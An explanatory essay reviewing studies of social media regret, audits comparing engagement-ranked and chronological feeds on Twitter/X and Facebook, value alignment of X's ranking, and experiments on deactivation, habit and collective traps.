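In *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026), 21 people, mostly undergraduates, rated their regret from 1 to 7 after 1,445 social media sessions. The average was 3.46, and the most common answer was 4, the middle of the scale. YouTube and TikTok had the highest averages (3.80 and 3.61) and LinkedIn the lowest (1.70). Stable differences between people explained only about a fifth of the variation, and most of the rest was between sessions by the same person.

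### Recommended posts, comments and empty feeds

Participants in Cho's study regretted viewing content more than they regretted sending messages, searching or posting. On Instagram, they regretted viewing stories, which disappear after 24 hours, more than ordinary posts from the same accounts. One participant described flipping through stories "to just waste time rather than actually viewing it". The paper also reports how large such differences are, but it appears to wrongly present its regression coefficients as multiples (some are around −13), so only the direction of the differences is safe to use.

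Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, looked more closely at what people had on their screens. Seventeen adults in the United States installed an app that asked, during selected periods of phone use, why they had just opened Instagram or whatever it was. It then took a screenshot every five seconds. Each evening the participants went back through the screenshots and rated how much they regretted each session. GPT-4o, a language model that can read images, sorted 34,313 screenshots from five social media apps by activity, such as messaging or viewing recommended posts. In a test, its labels agreed with those of the researchers 79% of the time. (The researchers left out X because they often couldn't tell its For You feed from its Following feed.)

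People regretted sessions spent mainly on recommended posts more than sessions spent mainly on posts from accounts they followed, and they regretted messaging and searching least. They regretted sessions spent mainly on comments about as much as those spent on recommended posts, although the difference between comments and followed posts wasn't statistically clear. The shares of recommended posts, comments and followed posts each still predicted regret after the researchers allowed for why people had opened the app, how long they stayed and which app it was.

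Some participants called recommended posts "random", even though a model had picked the posts for them personally. One explained that the posts came from strangers. A model can predict quite well what someone will watch without finding anything they care about. Some recommendations do match people's interests. A student in Cho's study who liked dancing had no regrets about the dance videos that Instagram suggested.

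People also regretted looking at posts from accounts they followed, but for a different reason. They opened the app out of habit, found nothing new since they had looked five minutes earlier, and lingered anyway. In Cho's data, regret over followed posts came mostly near the start of a session, while regrets after ten minutes were mostly about recommended posts and videos. A reverse-chronological feed would remove the endless supply of strangers' posts, but it wouldn't stop people from checking when there was nothing new. These habitual checks also fit poorly with Kleinberg and colleagues' model of weak self-control, in which the patient self decides whether to open the app.

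An app's layout can matter as much as how it ranks posts. Instagram put its search box on the same page as its suggested posts. When one of Cho's participants went there to search, they would tap on an interesting post first because it would be gone by the time they finished.

### Long sessions and unplanned ones

Platforms treat viewing time as a sign that people like what they see. Ahmed and colleagues compared how well session length, which phones logged, and what they call the intention-usage gap predict regret. They measured the gap by asking participants after each session whether they had spent less or more time than they had intended, on a scale from 1 ("much less") to 7 ("much more").

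On its own, the gap predicted regret about twice as strongly as length did, with coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36. (These appear to be points on the seven-point regret scale per standard deviation of the predictor.) When the researchers put both into one regression, the gap's coefficient fell only slightly, to 0.72, while length's halved to 0.18. Based on simple correlations, the gap accounts for about 23% of the variation in regret and length for about 4%.

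A 2018 study by Kai Lukoff and others covered 86,402 sessions of app use. The length of a session didn't predict how meaningful or how problematic it felt, but whether someone had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit did matter. The evidence may be weaker than the number of sessions suggests, because researchers in studies of this kind usually ask people about only some of the logged sessions.

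Guo and colleagues, however, found that longer sessions brought more regret, even after controlling for people's intentions and what they had viewed. This conflicts with Ahmed's result less than it seems to. Someone who plans to spend five minutes and stays for thirty has overrun by twenty-five, so a regression that includes the overrun already accounts for much of the harm done by the extra minutes. The fall to 0.18 suggests that people regret long sessions mostly when they hadn't planned them, but it doesn't show that length is harmless.

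The gap may also be a weaker predictor than it seems, because participants reported it in the same survey as their regret, and someone who is annoyed with herself may exaggerate how far she overran. Time measured by the phone doesn't have this bias. A fairer comparison would ask people, before the app opened, how long they meant to stay. The average answer about the gap was 4.19. If 4 means "about as long as I intended", the typical session hardly overran, and the regret comes from a minority that did.

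Even so, viewing time looks like a poor guide to what people will endorse later. It was only weakly related to regret, and longer sessions brought somewhat more regret. But these studies timed whole sessions, whereas X predicts how long a viewer will stay on one post. Somebody could spend two minutes on an excellent post during a short visit. None of the three studies matched regret to individual posts, though some of Cho's participants said they would have liked to mark particular videos.

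People also judge the same amount of use differently depending on what they gave up for it. In Ahmed's study, regret was about 0.3 points higher between midnight and 10 a.m., after adjusting for night sessions being longer. Participants in Cho's study said they had lost out on sleep, coursework and conversation at meals. Ahmed's study also estimated that regret was 0.18 points higher when people came to social media straight from a work app, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no difference.

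In Guo's figures, regret depended much more on why people opened a social media app than on whether they got sidetracked. Average regret was 2.87 when people meant to communicate and did nothing else, and 3.02 when they meant to communicate but did other things as well. It was 3.95 when they set out to browse social media, even though most of them then did so. People regretted sessions with no specific goal most of all. Ahmed and colleagues, however, cite Guo's study as evidence that regret is highest when people depart from their original goal.

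A platform that wanted to avoid regret would need to know a lot about each user. Ahmed's group trained a model to predict, before a session began, whether the user would regret it more than their typical session. Using only phone data, such as the time of day and recent screen time, the model did moderately well for people whose earlier ratings were in its training data. Given one session with above-typical regret and one without, it ranked the first higher about 73% of the time. For people whose ratings were not in the training data, it did so about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model had no data about the posts, which a platform would have, so a platform could probably do better. It would still have to ask people about regret, which few platforms do as often as they log clicks.

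### Regret over months and years

A week of prompts can't show whether people still regret their use a year later. Surveys about social media as a whole come closer to measuring that, but their questions are often about something else. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who campaigns against teenage social media use, drew on a 2024 Harris poll that asked young adults whether they wished particular platforms had never been invented. A student could wish TikTok had never been invented because of what it has done to her friends but be content with her own evenings on it, or she could regret most of those evenings and still be glad it exists.

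Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used regret in another sense in its "YouTube Regrets" project. Volunteers installed a browser extension and reported videos they wished they hadn't seen. Their reports gave outsiders a rare view of what YouTube was recommending. But people who already worried about the site had more reason to volunteer, and a complaint about a violent or misleading video isn't a judgement about wasted time. We therefore can't use the reports to estimate what share of ordinary viewing people regret.

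The main counter-evidence comes from a 2026 study in which the Irish researcher Eoin Whelan tested Haidt's claim. Marginal Revolution's *Do teens regret their social media use?* includes a summary of the study by Chris Ferguson, who is openly sceptical of what he calls panics over social media. Whelan asked 389 people aged 20 to 24, all of whom had used social media as teenagers, how much they regretted each of twenty things about those years. Spending too much time on social media ranked 13th overall, while not sticking up for oneself ranked first and being too self-conscious second. Young women ranked social media 11th and young men ranked it 13th. People who regretted the time more were no less satisfied with their lives.

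This is a useful check on studies that ask only about phones. But a rank doesn't show how strong a regret is, and the 13th item on a list can still trouble people a good deal. The list also favours regrets about things people failed to do. The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, on whose work Guo and colleagues draw, found that people regret what they did more in the short term and what they failed to do more in the long term. Four of Whelan's top five were failures to do something, including not documenting memories, not learning practical skills and not getting help with mental health. Time on social media is something people did, so we would expect it to rank lower over the years even if it had been a serious mistake.

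According to Ferguson, only two regrets went with lower life satisfaction, not having worked harder at school and not having exercised. Hours on a phone could crowd out both schoolwork and exercise. A person who spent her evenings scrolling at sixteen might, at twenty-three, remember only that she never revised. But she might also have avoided revision without a phone. The ranking can't distinguish these two cases, so Whelan's result counts against the idea that young adults see social media as one of their biggest mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that the time did them no harm.

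### How far to trust a regret rating

The three session studies had 67 participants in total, most of them students or in their early twenties. Cho's participants were at one of Korea's top universities during the semester, when losing an hour may matter more than usual. Ahmed's group recruited people who already used social media for at least an hour or two a day, and one participant supplied about 17% of all the sessions. Guo's sample was older and more varied, but twelve of the seventeen were women. The agreement between the studies on recommended posts is encouraging, but the samples are too small and narrow for either a third of sessions or 3.46 out of 7 to serve as an estimate for the billions of people who use feeds.

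Students may also report more regret than they feel, because they know that scrolling has a bad name and tapping a box takes little effort. The way researchers ask may add to the effect. Participants in Cho's study told interviewers that ordinary screen-time figures let them excuse themselves, because the total included messages to friends. One said that a report of ten minutes on the news feed would show that those minutes had been unintended. The detailed report may have helped people see their use clearly, or it may have led them to disapprove of it.

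Some of what people do is stronger evidence of regret than what they say. Several of Ahmed's interviewees had installed blockers or set limits for themselves, then found ways around them. Others in both studies wanted to remove a single feature, such as Instagram's Reels or KakaoTalk's news tab, while keeping the rest of the app. This fits weak self-control better than it fits Hébert and Zhong's theory. Ahmed and colleagues also cite a field experiment with 280 people who used One Sec, an app that makes them wait briefly before another app opens and offers to cancel. Over six weeks they opened the apps 57% less often, which suggests that many of those visits weren't worth a few seconds' wait. Economists have also estimated overuse from how people respond to payments and limits.

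Even sincere regret may have little to do with the feed. Psychologists describe regret as an emotion of self-blame, and one of Ahmed's participants felt it most when avoiding a task at work. That person might have regretted playing a computer game just as much. In other cases people blame themselves for something the platform arranged, such as the suggested posts they see on the way to the search box. Regret can therefore overstate or understate the feed's share of the responsibility. To isolate the feed's effect, researchers would need to randomly assign people different feeds and compare their regret, which none of these three studies did.

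People also won't report a loss they haven't noticed. Cho and colleagues asked about regret only right after a session, and they discarded prompts that went unanswered for five minutes. They point out that someone who has just enjoyed several very interesting videos may feel no regret until hours later, when an assignment is late. Guo's evening ratings would capture that regret, but not regret over poor sleep that night or a gradual loss of interest in seeing friends.

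## Do feeds trained on engagement show people what they say they value?

People regret whole sessions, so a platform can't tell from their regret which posts it should have left out. An audit compares the posts themselves. A user installs a browser extension that copies the posts the platform's ranking picked for her. At the same time, the researchers collect the posts a reverse-chronological feed would have shown her. They mix the two sets and ask her the same questions about every post.

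The researchers compare the ranked feed with a chronological one because a user's own choices about whom to follow explain much of what she sees. If she follows forty angry commentators, her feed will be angry however the platform ranks it. But even if the ranked feed is angrier, she may prefer those commentators' angry posts, and she can't follow only those. So the researchers also have to ask her whether she wants each post.

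### Twitter in February 2023

Milli and colleagues published an audit of this kind in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in March 2025. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States let an extension copy the top ten posts from their engagement-based feed while it hid the page. The researchers also fetched, directly from Twitter, the ten newest posts by accounts each person followed. Some people took part more than once, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds. On average, the two feeds in a pair shared 2.35 of their ten posts.

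Participants judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy each post's author was, and how the post made them feel. If a post was about a political or social issue, they also said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the other side, and whether it changed how they felt about the left and the right. For every post, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it. The table gives the difference between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

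| Outcome | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 | |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 | |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Anxiety felt by the reader | +0.12 | |
| Sadness felt by the reader | +0.09 | |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | |
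| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 | |
| Reader's feelings about the side they oppose | −0.17 | |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 | |
| Reader wants posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

To get these figures, Milli and colleagues averaged each person's answers over about ten posts, then compared the difference between feeds with how much the chronological averages varied from person to person. Averages vary less than single posts do, so an effect of 0.47 means that the ranked feed as a whole was noticeably angrier, but the difference between one ranked post and one chronological post would be harder to spot. The researchers scored every non-political post as zero for partisanship and hostility, so those figures would rise if the ranking picked more political posts, even if the political posts themselves were no more hostile.

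The researchers had predicted that the ranked feed would make people happier and less angry, because a pleasant feed should keep people coming back. Users felt a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Users wanted the ranked posts slightly more than the chronological ones overall, but they wanted the ranked political posts less. The gap between engagement and stated preference is therefore concentrated in political content. Outside politics, Twitter's ranking seems to have served people about as well as a chronological feed, or somewhat better. This audit doesn't support the claim that engagement-based ranking mostly shows people things they don't want. But ranking raised how much users wanted the posts by only 0.06, which is a small benefit given that Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based feed.

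A separate audit from the same winter suggests how heavily the ranking relied on engagement. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, found that the ranking cut the visibility of posts with no likes by 88%. They counted the likes weeks after the posts went up, so some posts may have had none because the ranking had shown them to few people. According to Milli and colleagues, the audit also found that the ranking picked more emotional posts than a chronological feed would.

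### Matching a person's values to their feed

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked at users' values instead of their opinions of single posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 active X users in the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They copied each person's For You and Following feeds and surveyed their values using a scheme developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It has 19 basic values arranged in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. They fall into four clusters:

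- self-transcendence, such as caring for others and protecting nature
- conservation, such as tradition, security and following rules
- self-enhancement, such as power and achievement
- openness to change, such as independence and new experiences

To compare a feed with these values, the researchers had to decide which values each post expressed, and people disagree about that. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 people labelled 30 posts each. Everyone who read the post "Not every disability is visible!" thought it strongly expressed concern for all people and had nothing to do with tradition, but they were split on whether it expressed humility. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a language model on the labels and adapted its predictions to each reader, using a few of that reader's own ratings. Readers agreed with these predictions more than they agreed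 with one another (the rank correlation was 66% higher), but agreement between readers was low. Random errors in the labels would mostly move the study's correlations towards zero, whereas a consistent bias in the model could raise or lower them.

The 2026 study then estimated how the values in a post affected its chances of promotion into the For You feed, using posts from accounts that each person followed. X most strongly promoted posts that expressed conservation (a coefficient of 0.133), followed by posts that expressed openness to change (0.034). It demoted posts that expressed self-enhancement (−0.036) and self-transcendence (−0.054).

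For each participant, the researchers compared two rankings of the 19 values, one by how important the person said they were and one by how much X promoted them. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of value $i$, and there are $n$ values, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

$\rho$ equals 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, one user might rank the four clusters with self-transcendence first, then openness, conservation and self-enhancement. Her ranks differ from X's by 3, 0, 2 and 1, so $\rho = 1 - 6 \times 14/60 = -0.4$. Another user might put conservation first, then self-transcendence, openness and self-enhancement. His ranks differ from X's by 0, 2, 1 and 1, which gives +0.4, so the same ranking by X can go against one user's values and suit another's.

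Across all 19 values, the average correlation between people's own values and those X promoted was −0.150. The accounts people followed matched their values much better, with an average correlation of +0.302. This match was about equally close for both parties, while the other results differed by party.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
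| Values X promoted, in a second study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values users believed X promoted | +0.031 | +0.162 |
| Posts they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

The correlation of −0.150 describes only how the ranking shifts the selection of posts. That selection fitted the user's values quite well beforehand, so the resulting feed may still fit them on the whole. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the shift. Even the most promoted of the 19 values, conformity to rules, had a coefficient of only 0.023. The analysis also leaves out posts by strangers, which the For You feed contains. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero and changed sign in the second study. The misalignment therefore appears mainly among Democrats, and the researchers collected the main sample in the two months before a presidential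 election.

### What a reply teaches the feed

Epstein and colleagues think replies explain why a ranking trained on people's behaviour would promote values those people don't hold. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats' replies went, on average, slightly more often to posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but in 2023 Twitter weighted them much more heavily than likes. A user who argues with a post she dislikes may, like Sen's nurse, be acting on her values, but the model learns to predict more replies of that kind and shows her more posts that offend those values.

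The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers logged likes, reposts and replies for 24 hours, but only 961 of these, from 149 people, involved posts whose values they had labelled. If 6.8% of those were replies, the whole comparison rests on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs to be tested in a larger, causal study. Stanford HAI overstates the finding when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies, showed the opposite pattern.

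X didn't respond to a request for comment, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the heavy weighting of replies was "no longer true". He agreed that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts designed to make people angry), and that X had known angry replies led people to see more ragebait. He wrote that X had since given the prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which had reduced ragebait about tenfold. X's August code does raise the reply weight for users who follow each other, but only fourfold, by adding 15 points.

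Outsiders can't check the claimed reduction, and Bier had an interest in presenting the problem as solved. His account of the cause is more persuasive, because X can see every reply on the platform and a former executive gains little by inventing a fault in his own product. That account is arguably better evidence for the loop than the 65 replies.

### Quick choices and slow ones

People put different amounts of thought into liking a post, replying to one and adding a friend. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) argues that people show more prejudice when they choose quickly, so an algorithm trained on quick choices will pick up prejudice that users would reject if they stopped to think.

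The researchers first tested this in an online experiment in which 981 people chose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers. They randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested different races and genders. Some participants had five minutes, a clock that counted down in milliseconds, and a warning that this was not much time. Others had fifteen minutes and a message that this was plenty. Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone from their own group, compared with 3.1 points for those in a hurry.

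The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first ranked films recommended by someone from the user's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, and the second ranked them about one place higher. A ranking can exaggerate a small preference, because a film that the model predicts a user has a 20.1% chance of choosing will always appear above one with a 20.0% chance.

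A second experiment, with 753 white men, fits the theory less well. Their preference for their own group was 0.8 points when they had plenty of time and 0.5 points when they hurried, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The algorithm trained on hurried choices was still more biased, by 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the one trained on unhurried choices. Agan and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can bring out a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves, because it averages away people's many other reasons for choosing. That may be right, but these men didn't become visibly more biased when hurried, so the experiment adds little support for the claim about speed.

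The researchers also audited Facebook. Over video calls, 662 users in the United States shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see posts by people in their News Feed, from 1 ("can skip") to 7. Posts that users wanted more tended to rank higher. But when a user wanted two posts equally, the one by a friend of their own race tended to rank above the one by a friend of another race. Own-race posts in the least wanted quarter ranked nearly as high as other-race posts in the next quarter up. For 436 of these users, the researchers also audited People You May Know, which suggests new friends, and detected no bias. In a separate survey, people said they thought more carefully about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to react to. An audit in India comparing Hindus and Muslims showed the same pattern. The theory predicts this pattern, but the two algorithms differ in many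 other ways, so the speed of people's choices may not explain the difference in bias.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared the posts young American adults engaged with to the posts they said they wanted. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react by instinct. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, such as conspiracy pages, hyper-partisan pages and outlets with poor reliability ratings. In the timed feed, however, they engaged with high-quality sources no more than with low-quality ones.

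The final sample was only 20 people, and the researchers excluded anyone who didn't show the gap, so we can't use the study to estimate how common the gap is. In their recruitment figures, 34 of 38 eligible people engaged with low-quality news after giving it at most one coin. But that is not surprising, because they were being timed and had been told to act on instinct.

In interviews, the same 20 people each built a feed for an invented user, who was a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They ranked fifteen posts and could remove some. Their feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top than a feed that ranked the posts by total engagement. They also resembled the engagement-ranked feed even less than random selections would have. But the engagement-ranked feed was a crude stand-in for what Facebook or X would show, because it wasn't personalized.

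### Are stated preferences any better?

Defenders of revealed preference suspect that survey answers are only aspirational. The study of X is especially open to this objection because people almost everywhere say that caring for others is among their highest values, so a feed that demotes posts about caring will look misaligned with most people. People also don't necessarily want to read about the values they hold. A nurse, for example, may care deeply about others and still want football scores when she gets home.

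Agan and colleagues considered whether their Facebook users had just told the interviewer what sounded good. When they asked 50 of the users what the study was about, none mentioned race. They also argue that if users had overstated their interest in other groups' posts, the same dishonesty should have produced an apparent bias in friend suggestions. This second argument is weaker than it seems because, for friend suggestions, they asked users how familiar each person was, and people have less reason to misstate that than to misstate whose posts they want to see.

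Milli and colleagues found a different problem when they simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of the roughly twenty posts a participant had rated as 1 if the participant wanted posts like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. These posts were less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement-based feed, and happier. But almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing posts by the other political side, and almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Readers also felt much the same about the two sides after seeing either feed's posts.

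Participants neither asked for posts from the other side nor turned down insults aimed at it. This makes their stated preferences look partisan, but it also weakens the suspicion that those preferences are merely aspirational. People who wanted to seem fair-minded would have done both, so the participants probably meant what they said. On Facebook, ranking by stated preferences reduced the advantage of users' own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may differ from racial and religious bias because people hold it deliberately, in which case making them decide more slowly won't remove it.

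The wording of the question also matters. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study built feeds with about as much political variety as the engagement-ordered one, but they were choosing from a pool the researchers had deliberately balanced, and deciding what someone else should see. People may favor their own political side when asked whether they want more posts like this one, but give more weight to balance when they design a feed for a stranger.

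The simulated feed can be improved fairly easily. Many posts tie because participants have only three possible answers. If a participant says yes to fourteen posts, the researchers can choose the ten least hostile. When Milli and colleagues broke ties this way, hostile content fell sharply without any increase in posts from the reader's own side. However, this adds a goal that users didn't ask for and that somebody has to choose. Epstein told 404 Media that he worries about "value echo chambers" if feeds follow people's values too closely, even though his group has built a tool that lets users rank posts by values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach.

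The objection that survey answers can be wishful thinking is a good reason not to rank feeds by survey answers alone, but it doesn't justify ranking them by engagement. A platform that treats an angry reply as a request for more of the same has misunderstood the user, even if half of what she says in surveys is unreliable.

### What one snapshot misses

An audit compares two feeds at one moment, after the ranking has influenced both. If angry posts reach more people, authors learn to write them, and those posts then appear in the chronological feed too. Users also follow accounts they first found in the ranked feed. Both effects make the two feeds more alike, so an audit may underestimate how much the ranking has changed what people see. The ranking may also have changed what users say they want, as the recommender did with the imaginary Bob.

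The two main audits also describe rankings that X has since replaced. Three days into Milli's study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had built a system to show Elon Musk's posts first. A two-week audit records what the company was doing during those two weeks, and the auditor may mistake that for a general property of engagement-based ranking.

Participants also did not use the feeds as they normally would. They answered a long list of questions about some twenty posts, whereas a typical Twitter session covers about thirty, many of which people scroll past. An average over the first ten posts could miss the one post that a user remembers for a week. Ranked posts made readers feel slightly worse about the other side while reading, but nobody checked how they felt the next day, and finding out whether the effect lasts would take an experiment of several weeks.

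## Are people better or worse off for using these feeds?

Researchers can learn how a feed affects people over several weeks by taking it away from a random group and comparing them with the other participants. Some experiments removed a whole service, some reduced the time people spent on it, and a few switched off only the algorithm that ranks the posts.

### A few weeks without Facebook or Instagram

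The largest experiment on leaving a service took place before the 2020 US presidential election. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The others were paid $25 to stay off for just the first week, so everyone went through the same procedure and the groups differed for five weeks. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

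Staying off Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result is not statistically significant after the researchers adjust for the number of outcomes they tested. Both effects are small. The Facebook effect would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile. Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, so staying off Facebook helped about 22% as much and staying off Instagram about 15%.

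Smaller experiments had found larger gains. A 2020 study co-written by two of the same researchers, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, reported a gain of 0.09 after four weeks without Facebook. Seven earlier experiments, none with more than 1,955 participants, found an average gain of 0.11 when weighted by their precision. Some people may also benefit more than the average. Leaving Instagram improved mood by 0.111 among women aged 18 to 24, while the gains from leaving Facebook were larger for people over 35. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so another study needs to confirm them.

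About a quarter of the participants let the researchers track their phones. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day in its app, but their total phone use fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day in its app and moved all of that time to other apps. The experiment therefore compares Facebook or Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat, web browsing and other activities, some of which also involve feeds ranked by engagement. If those other apps are as bad for people's mood as Facebook and Instagram, the experiment underestimates the harm from feeds as a group.

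The participants were also unusual. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and everyone who joined had to agree to leave the platform for $25 a week, which excluded those who valued it most. Meta employees were among the authors, although the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and text.

### Habit and overuse

People may spend longer on a feed than they would like because they give in to temptation in the moment, or because they have built up a habit over months. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to separate these two causes with a 2020 experiment on about 2,000 American adults, tracking their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They call use habit-forming if using more now makes a person want more later. This need not be bad, since the person may simply have found accounts they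 like. People have a self-control problem if they use more than they would have chosen for themselves in advance.

To measure habit, the researchers paid a random quarter of participants to use the apps less. For three weeks these people earned $2.50 for each hour they cut, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. That drop shows only that people respond to money, but after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. This is evidence of habit, because without one they should have gone straight back to their old use.

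To measure self-control, the researchers gave a separate random group a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Limits took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override them immediately. Such a tool can only get in the way of someone who always keeps to her plans. Yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the last weeks of the experiment, without being paid to. Their use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day. They were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. These results are hard to reconcile with Hébert and Zhong's perfectly rational user.

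The two results have to be combined, because each reinforces the other. Giving in today strengthens the habit, which raises use tomorrow. In a simplified version of the paper's model, a person's use in a three-week period is

$$x_t = a + g + k s_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t),$$

where $a$ is the use she would choose in advance if she had no habit, $g$ is what temptation adds, $s_t$ is her stock of past use, $k$ is how strongly that stock affects her, and $\rho$ is how much of it survives into the next period. The experiment supplies rough values for these quantities.

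- The bonus cut use by 56 minutes, which lowered the next period's stock by $56\rho$ and the next period's use by $56k\rho$. Since use was 19 minutes lower, $k\rho = 19/56 = 0.34$.
- One period later, the model puts the reduction at $0.34 \times (56\rho + 19)$. It was 12 minutes, so $\rho$ is about 0.29.
- If use stays the same from period to period, the stock settles at $\rho x/(1-\rho)$. Suppose the limits remove all temptation, so that $g$ is 22 minutes. Without temptation, use would eventually fall by $22/(1 - 0.34/0.71)$, or about 42 minutes a day.

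The paper's fuller estimate is 48 minutes, or 31% of the time people spent on the six apps. The simplified version assumes that people ignore how today's use affects tomorrow's habit. Participants came close to doing so. They knew about the bonus three weeks ahead and correctly predicted that it would have lasting effects, but they hardly cut down beforehand.

The 31% figure covers more than feeds, because it includes time on web browsers and messages to friends. Participants also had help setting limits that matched their ideal use, and they might have set fewer on their own. The figure is also an average across people who differ widely. According to the model, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

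Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) later estimated in *Digital addiction* that this overuse costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year for all social media users in the United States. That is less than 30 cents for each hour of overuse. The estimate is low because their model treats most of the excess minutes as worth nearly as much to the user as whatever she would otherwise have done. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, unwanted posts are worth nothing, and the user loses the full value of her time. If that is closer to the truth, she loses far more from the same 48 minutes. The experiment measured how much people overuse the apps, but its results can't show which model values the extra time correctly.

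The effects on well-being were again modest. The bonus raised a broader well-being index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better and were less distracted. The limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

People can also overuse something and still be much better off for having it. In their later paper, Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that a single social media platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. If those estimates are right, overuse takes away only part of a large benefit. But researchers often estimate this surplus by asking how much someone would have to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else stays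 on it, which can be misleading.

### Paying for everyone to quit

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students to value four weeks without TikTok or Instagram under three conditions. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave the platform on their own. They then asked how much the student would need if the other participating students at the university were also being paid to leave. Finally, they asked whether the student would need to be paid, or would be willing to pay, to have all the participating students taken off the platform, including themselves. The choices could have real consequences, because the researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university.

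| Average answer, or share of users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users asked for to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment users asked for if others were leaving too | $40 | $36 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Users who would rather everyone left | 64% | 48% |
| Amount non-users would pay for users to leave | $67 | $39 |

A consistent person could give the answers in both the first and third rows, even though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose a life in which nobody uses TikTok is worth $0 to a student. If she would pay $28 for that life, her present one, in which she and her friends all use TikTok, is worth −$28. She would also need $59 to quit while her friends stayed, so being the only one without it is worth −$28 − $59 = −$87. Since −$28 is better than −$87, she keeps using the app. She doesn't lack self-control and isn't mistaken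 about what she will get out of it, yet she would be better off if TikTok didn't exist.

Economists usually value a product by comparing using it with not using it, while taking everyone else's behavior as given. That works for toothpaste, because a person who doesn't buy it is no worse off when others do. On social media, other people's use makes anyone who leaves worse off. The reason participants gave most often for staying was fear of missing out. Samuelson's shopper could have bought either basket, but no individual student can choose a university without TikTok. Her use shows that she prefers being on TikTok to being left out. A platform's A/B tests on retention can't detect the problem either, because she will keep coming back.

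The second row shows a more familiar effect. Users asked for about a third less to give up TikTok if others were leaving too, because the app is more useful when their friends are on it. Other people's use therefore makes the app more attractive and leaving it more painful. Neither effect requires a ranking algorithm, so a reverse-chronological feed could produce the same trap. But a feed that holds people's attention better could make the trap worse if it leads each student's friends to spend more time there.

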